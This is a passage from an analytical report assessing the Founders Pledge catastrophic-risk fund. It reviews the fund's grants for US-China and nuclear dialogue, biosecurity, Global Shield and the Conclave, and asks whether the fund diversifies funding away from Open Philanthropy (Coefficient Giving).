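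Under many of the proposals, governments would only "consider" or "explore" a measure. This wording probably made it easier for organisations from rival states to sign, but it gives officials less to act on. Unofficial talks had also produced a similar statement without INHR. After experts met in Beijing in November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and a Chinese arms control association issued joint priorities on biosecurity and AI. INHR's list has wider support, including from organisations in Russia and India.

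The best evidence of influence on governments comes from participants. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a meeting that closely matches INHR's, though the article doesn't name the organiser. An anonymous participant said that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi without unofficial talks. The claim is plausible, because former officials can pass ideas to their old colleagues. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards. But the participant had reason to think the talks mattered, and credited unofficial dialogue in general. The series had also taken up AI in about 2018, years before the fund existed.

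In 2025 the fund gave the Institute for Security and Technology $140,000 to plan unofficial talks on advanced AI. In May 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to launch a new official dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes the institute's quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing as a foundation for serious dialogue. The timing is consistent with the grant having helped, but doesn't show that it did. The governments had already held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, so they did not need the institute to suggest the idea.

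### The Pacific Forum's nuclear talks

Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran the US-China nuclear talks that Founders Pledge cited as urgently needing funding. The talks lost their US government funding in 2019, and the institute had not been able to host them in person since. After Founders Pledge recommended a $200,000 grant in September 2023, the participants met in person for the first time in five years. The fund added $250,000 in 2025 for a new dialogue that also includes Russia.

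This is one of the better cases for counterfactual impact, because the talks had gone without their main funding for four years and no other donor had revived them. But China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, so meeting in person would have been difficult in most of those years even with funding. Another US-China dialogue, run by the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, resumed in person in October 2023 after nearly four years, also with money from Founders Pledge members.

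Founders Pledge reports that the experts met, but does not say what they agreed on or whether any official used it. An outside donor paid for the 2023 grant, so donors to the fund can take credit only for what the 2025 money adds, not for restarting the talks.

### DNA screening and protective equipment

An outside donor also paid for the largest biosecurity grant. In October 2023 the fund's managers recommended $3 million to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes safeguards against the misuse of biology. Hannah Yang, who handles communications for Founders Pledge's researchers, writes that the Nuclear Threat Initiative brought them the idea. IBBIS opened officially in February 2024 and released the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source DNA synthesis screening tool meant to help companies notice when a customer orders genetic material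 that could be used to make a dangerous pathogen.

The organisation and the tool both exist, so this grant has produced more than most. Whether it has made anyone safer depends on how many DNA suppliers use the tool, how many of them already screened their orders, and how often it catches a dangerous order. Founders Pledge gives no figures for these. An attacker can also order from suppliers that don't screen. In December 2025, IBBIS and the other signatories of INHR's recommendations were still urging governments to establish screening policies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is well known and might have found another donor, though perhaps later or for a smaller grant.

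The fund's grants for protective equipment have fewer demonstrated results. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages giving and recommends funds to donors, lists two of these grants. One supports several years of research and advocacy by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wants the US Strategic National Stockpile to hold equipment good enough for the worst pandemics. The other supported a 2024 workshop in Southeast Asia run by Blueprint Biosecurity. Founders Pledge counts having "advocated" for such equipment among the fund's achievements, but advocacy is the activity the grants paid for. The relevant result would be a change in what the stockpile buys, and Founders Pledge has not reported one.

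### Global Shield and the Conclave

Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind. Founders Pledge says the joint grant of $550,000 allowed the group to launch. In September 2024 Global Shield held a summit on carrying out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a US law already in force. Founders Pledge notes that RAND, a research organisation, published its assessment of catastrophic risks after the summit, and that the Department of Homeland Security based a report to Congress on that assessment. But RAND staff attended the summit, and a study of that size takes a long time, so the work was almost certainly under way by then.

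Global Shield's other result is more impressive. Founders Pledge writes that the group worked with Congress to mandate a new review of the government's plans for continuing to operate in a disaster. Few other grants have led to a legal requirement. But Founders Pledge doesn't explain what Global Shield contributed or whether legislators had already planned the review. The group also had other possible backers. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants, includes $2.32 million for Global Shield, four times the joint grant. If that money came later, as seems likely, the earlier grant may have kept the group operating until then.

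The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks is the fund's best example of active grantmaking. Policymakers had complained that nobody kept track of the many unofficial dialogues, so some work was duplicated and some subjects were missed. In 2024 the fund's managers designed the Conclave with the US National Academy of Sciences and granted $429,000 for it. People who organise or follow these dialogues were to meet there twice a year to exchange information.

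The Conclave would probably not have existed in this form without the fund, whose managers helped to invent it. The grant equals between a tenth and two fifths of the estimated $1 million to $4 million that philanthropists give each year to the talks the Conclave is meant to improve. To be worth that cost, it would have to prevent a good deal of duplication or fill important gaps. Founders Pledge writes that the Conclave has since attracted other funders, which is encouraging, but doesn't name a dialogue that changed because of it.

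### No outside review yet

Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund. It had recommended the fund because Founders Pledge managed it, and had not examined the grants itself. It then adopted a stricter rule and now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators it has investigated and decided to rely on. Donors can still give to the fund through Giving What We Can's website.

In 2023, Giving What We Can said it had not yet evaluated the Founders Pledge fund but aimed to do so the following year (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*). It appears not to have done so. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) covers only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, both of which assess charities that help people alive today. Giving What We Can plans to expand the project but gives no date for evaluating the fund.

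The removal therefore shows nothing about the quality of the grants, because under the new rule Giving What We Can would have dropped any fund it had not evaluated, however good it was. The earlier recommendation was not good evidence in the fund's favour, since Giving What We Can had not evaluated the fund then either.

A review like Townsend's of Longview could show whether the Founders Pledge fund's managers consider failure and other funders more carefully than their public reports suggest, but it would not settle what the grants achieved. Townsend read confidential documents, including the reasoning behind six grants or grant investigations, and looked at how Longview chose projects and worked with other funders. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation in that round. Townsend warned that experts in this field often disagree on whether a grant does good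 or harm, and that it is hard to trace effects to particular projects.

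## Whether the fund makes the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy

The fund could be useful as a second funder even if it chose grants no better than Open Philanthropy does. An organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may have to close if that funder decides to stop giving. In March 2025, for example, Breakthrough Energy suddenly announced that it would close its programme on American energy policy. Yang writes that Founders Pledge's climate fund granted $3.5 million the next month so that former Breakthrough staff could continue the work. A dominant funder can also pass on its blind spots to a whole field and its political associations to the groups it supports.

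Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, itself asked for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Good Ventures, its main funder, turns down some projects that Open Philanthropy considers outstanding, and may be a poor fit for some conservative AI policy groups. Groups that work on European policy benefit from recognisably European donors. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

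Open Philanthropy has also admitted to mistakes of judgement. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had spent too slowly on technical AI safety research, at roughly $50 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy later said it was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had funded such work in the meantime.

### What the fund claims

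When Founders Pledge launched the fund in 2022, it described the fund as "a complement to existing efforts" and expected to co-fund some projects with other longtermist grantmakers. By 2026 it was claiming more. It now says that it moves faster than the largest funders can and fills gaps where their money is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors, and it calls its independence "a strategic asset".

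The claim about speed is less convincing now than when it was made. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Founders Pledge doesn't publish decision times for its fund, which still had most of its money in the bank at the end of 2025.

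The claim about small gaps is stronger. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A funder that is short of staff and makes ever larger grants may well overlook a project that needs $63,000.

A claim to diversify funding can mean three different things:

- **New money:** donors pay for work they would not otherwise have supported.
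- **Separate judgement:** someone other than Open Philanthropy decides what deserves support.
- **Resilience:** a grantee can survive the loss of its main funder.

New money can come without separate judgement. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of that was probably new money, but donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice add little judgement of their own.

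### New money

The fund received $8.25 million in 2025, and at least some of it probably came from people who would not have given to this field on their own. Erik Byrenius, an investor and Founders Pledge member, says he focused on charities with proven short-term results until Founders Pledge opened his eyes to riskier bets. Changes like this bring in new money, but his statement is a testimonial and he doesn't say how much he gave to the fund. Another member, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, says he supports the fund because of advanced AI and geopolitical tension, but he may have wanted to give to such work anyway.

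New money diversifies a field only once a grantee receives it, so the table compares what the fund paid out in 2025 with the best available figure for each field. The rows overlap because some dialogues concern AI or nuclear weapons and all of the biosecurity money also counts as AI money.

| Field | The fund's grants in 2025 | Compared with | Grants as a share of that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $990,000 | $351 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 | 0.3% |
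| Biosecurity | $350,000 | $65 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 | 0.5% |
| Nuclear risk | $690,000 | $32.1 million from all philanthropy in 2021 | 2% |
| Dialogue | $930,000 | $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropy | 23% to 93% |

The fund is too small to noticeably change any funder's share of AI safety philanthropy. Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's own $168 million was between 22 and 37 percent. Its share may be higher, because the $168 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and may leave out grants for AI policy.

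Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to the same work in 2026. Unless other donors have also increased their giving about sixfold, the field now depends on Coefficient Giving more than it did in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, or about $11.4 million a day. The total the fund had received by the end of 2025 was less than that daily average.

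Biosecurity looks similar. Founders Pledge puts philanthropy for catastrophic biosecurity in the "tens to low hundreds of millions" a year, and Coefficient Giving had already given more than $150 million in 2026 when it published its figures. On the fund managers' advice, an outside donor gave $3 million to launch IBBIS. That equalled a tenth of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity giving in 2024, so it did more to diversify the field's funding than any of the fund's own grants.

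Founders Pledge members also give far more outside the fund. Founders Pledge's accounts list £2.3 million for the Alignment Research Center and £1.4 million for FAR.AI in 2023, each more than the fund granted for all AI work in 2025. The donors may have picked these organisations themselves. Either way, a gift to the fund doesn't increase this giving.

### Backchannel dialogue

The fund matters most in backchannel dialogue, but the share in the table is too generous. The estimate behind it covers only dialogues that involve the US, and backchannel dialogue means talks between rival states. Several of the 2025 grants fit that description badly:

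- The CNAS dialogue ($250,000) is between the US and Asian partners, not rivals.
- The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology ($140,000) paid for planning talks.
- The Brookings and Hoover institutions ($50,000) used their grant to brief American officials on talks that already existed.
- Inter Mediate ($40,000) works partly on relations between China and India.

This leaves $450,000 for INHR and Pacific Forum, or 11 to 45 percent of the estimated total. The true share is probably towards the lower end. If all philanthropists gave only $1 million, and all of the fund's $930,000 counted towards that total, everyone else would have given $70,000.

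Even a tenth of a field's funding is a lot for one small fund to provide, and it makes the field partly dependent on that fund. The fund's known grants for dialogue fell by at least four fifths between 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Some of the 2025 money may still be paying for meetings, but a convener that had counted on a renewal would have faced the kind of funding loss that diversification is supposed to protect against.

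### Nuclear risk and the consortium

The nuclear risk field's problem was losing a funder, the MacArthur Foundation, whose withdrawal "has devastated the field", according to Yang. Open Philanthropy had paid for research on nuclear winter, but it had no programme on nuclear war for the field to depend on. The focus areas listed on its website, for example on the grant page *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*, included AI, biosecurity and forecasting but not nuclear risk. The fund's nuclear grants therefore help to replace MacArthur's money but do not reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy.

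The largest remaining private funder is Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. In April 2025 it announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie Corporation over two years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined later.

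The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists each project's backers. Eleven projects have more than one backer, which should help them if a funder leaves. Longview supported ten projects, Carnegie eight and PAX sapiens five.

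Founders Pledge supported one of the consortium's twelve projects. Inter Mediate, whose team includes former diplomats and senior UN officials, received $440,000 to build crisis channels between pairs of nuclear-armed states. The fund paid $40,000 of this, less than one percent of everything the consortium awarded. In December 2025 the fund held $7.46 million, enough to pay for all twelve projects, although Founders Pledge says the consortium exists because the most promising projects need more money than single funders can provide. The fund may have had good reasons to hold back, such as doubts about the other eleven, but it has not given any. Founders Pledge may also have helped to design the consortium or review applications, which the grant figures would not show.

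The consortium opened a second call for applications in April 2026. It offered between $50,000 and $1 million per project and set a deadline of 29 May, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today's Nuclear Risks* (2026). It does not appear to have announced the winners by early December.

### Separate judgement

The nuclear grants are nevertheless the best evidence that the fund makes its own judgments. They made up about 41 percent of its 2025 grants, and the largest resulted from Founders Pledge's own right-of-boom research.

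A few grants also match the gaps that Open Philanthropy described. Hoover, a conservative institution, received a grant concerning advanced AI. Future Matters in Berlin and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London may benefit from a funder with German and British branches.

Elsewhere the two funders' choices overlap. Both have supported CNAS and Global Shield, though not necessarily for the same work. The overlap grew in 2026, when the fund moved into AI evaluations. Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do. The fund's evaluation grants went to narrower work and may have filled a gap, but Open Philanthropy had already funded the subject.

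The two organisations also reason alike. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and Founders Pledge also relies heavily on neglectedness. Grantmakers who share a method can miss the same things even when they disagree about particular projects. For instance, when Open Philanthropy was slow to fund technical AI safety, the fund's early grants that Founders Pledge has described went mostly to diplomacy, policy and biosecurity.

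### Can grantees survive without their main funder?

In 2025 the fund gave $100,000 to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, partly to widen the center's sources of money. The grant was to cover about 14 stories and one fellow's salary for a year. Founders Pledge also wanted it to attract matching money and help Tarbell find funders across the political spectrum. Having a range of funders matters particularly for journalists, because readers may distrust coverage of AI paid for by a single donor with strong views on the subject.

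Whether a match makes a grantee more independent depends on who provides it. Suppose a nonprofit receives $1 million from its main funder, or 67 percent of its budget, and $500,000 from others. A new $100,000 grant from another funder lowers the main funder's share to 62.5 percent. If the main funder matches the grant, its share falls only to about 65 percent. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered such matches to its own grantees. Founders Pledge doesn't say who was to match the Tarbell grant, how large Tarbell's budget is or how much of it comes from its biggest donor.

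Most of the fund's grants are too small or too short to carry an organisation through the loss of a major funder. FAR.AI, for instance, could not operate on the fund's grant alone if its other donors left. A seed grant can even increase the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Global Shield started with the fund's help and then probably received four times as much from Open Philanthropy. If so, the fund helped to create another organisation that relied heavily on that funder. The Conclave is a more encouraging case because it has since attracted other funders.

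### The ties between the two organisations

Open Philanthropy has supported Founders Pledge since 2016. It lists grants totaling $8.76 million by 2021, followed by $2.25 million in 2023 and $250,000 for a "Multiplier Initiative". In March 2025 it recommended another $4 million for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*. The total is about $15.3 million, more than four times what the fund had granted by the end of 2025.

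None of these grants was for the fund itself, but they help to pay the staff who choose its grants. The latest grant, of $4 million, covers 2025 and 2026 (Founders Pledge, 2025). That is $2 million a year, or about a fifth of the organisation's running costs in 2024. The trustees of Founders Pledge list dependence on a few donors among its main risks. At the end of 2024 it had enough cash for 19 months, or 27 months with the money donors had promised, so it could have kept running for a while after a sudden withdrawal of funding.

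Founders Pledge also has working ties to Coefficient Giving. Ruhl, the fund's first manager, now works on biosecurity there, and Founders Pledge says it works "particularly" with Coefficient Giving in that field to find gaps and bring in new donors. This collaboration may well attract new money, but it is weak evidence that Founders Pledge forms its own judgements.

Founders Pledge has also given money to Open Philanthropy. Its 2024 accounts list a grant of £5 million, with no stated purpose. The money can't have come from the fund, which had received only about $2.7 million in gifts by the end of that year. It may have gone to a pooled fund against lead poisoning that Open Philanthropy launched in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* thanks several named donors and "other supporters", but doesn't mention Founders Pledge. In 2023, Founders Pledge had granted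 £5.2 million to a charity that fights lead poisoning, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

No published document gives Open Philanthropy a vote or veto over the fund's grants, and the nuclear grants suggest the managers are free to follow their own research. Ruhl's move doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced his earlier choices either, since people often change employers in such a small field. Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because the grant record wouldn't show whether managers had avoided a project they expected a major donor to dislike. The ties also weaken the fund's political advantage, since anyone who wants to link a grantee to Open Philanthropy can find the payments to Founders Pledge in a public database.
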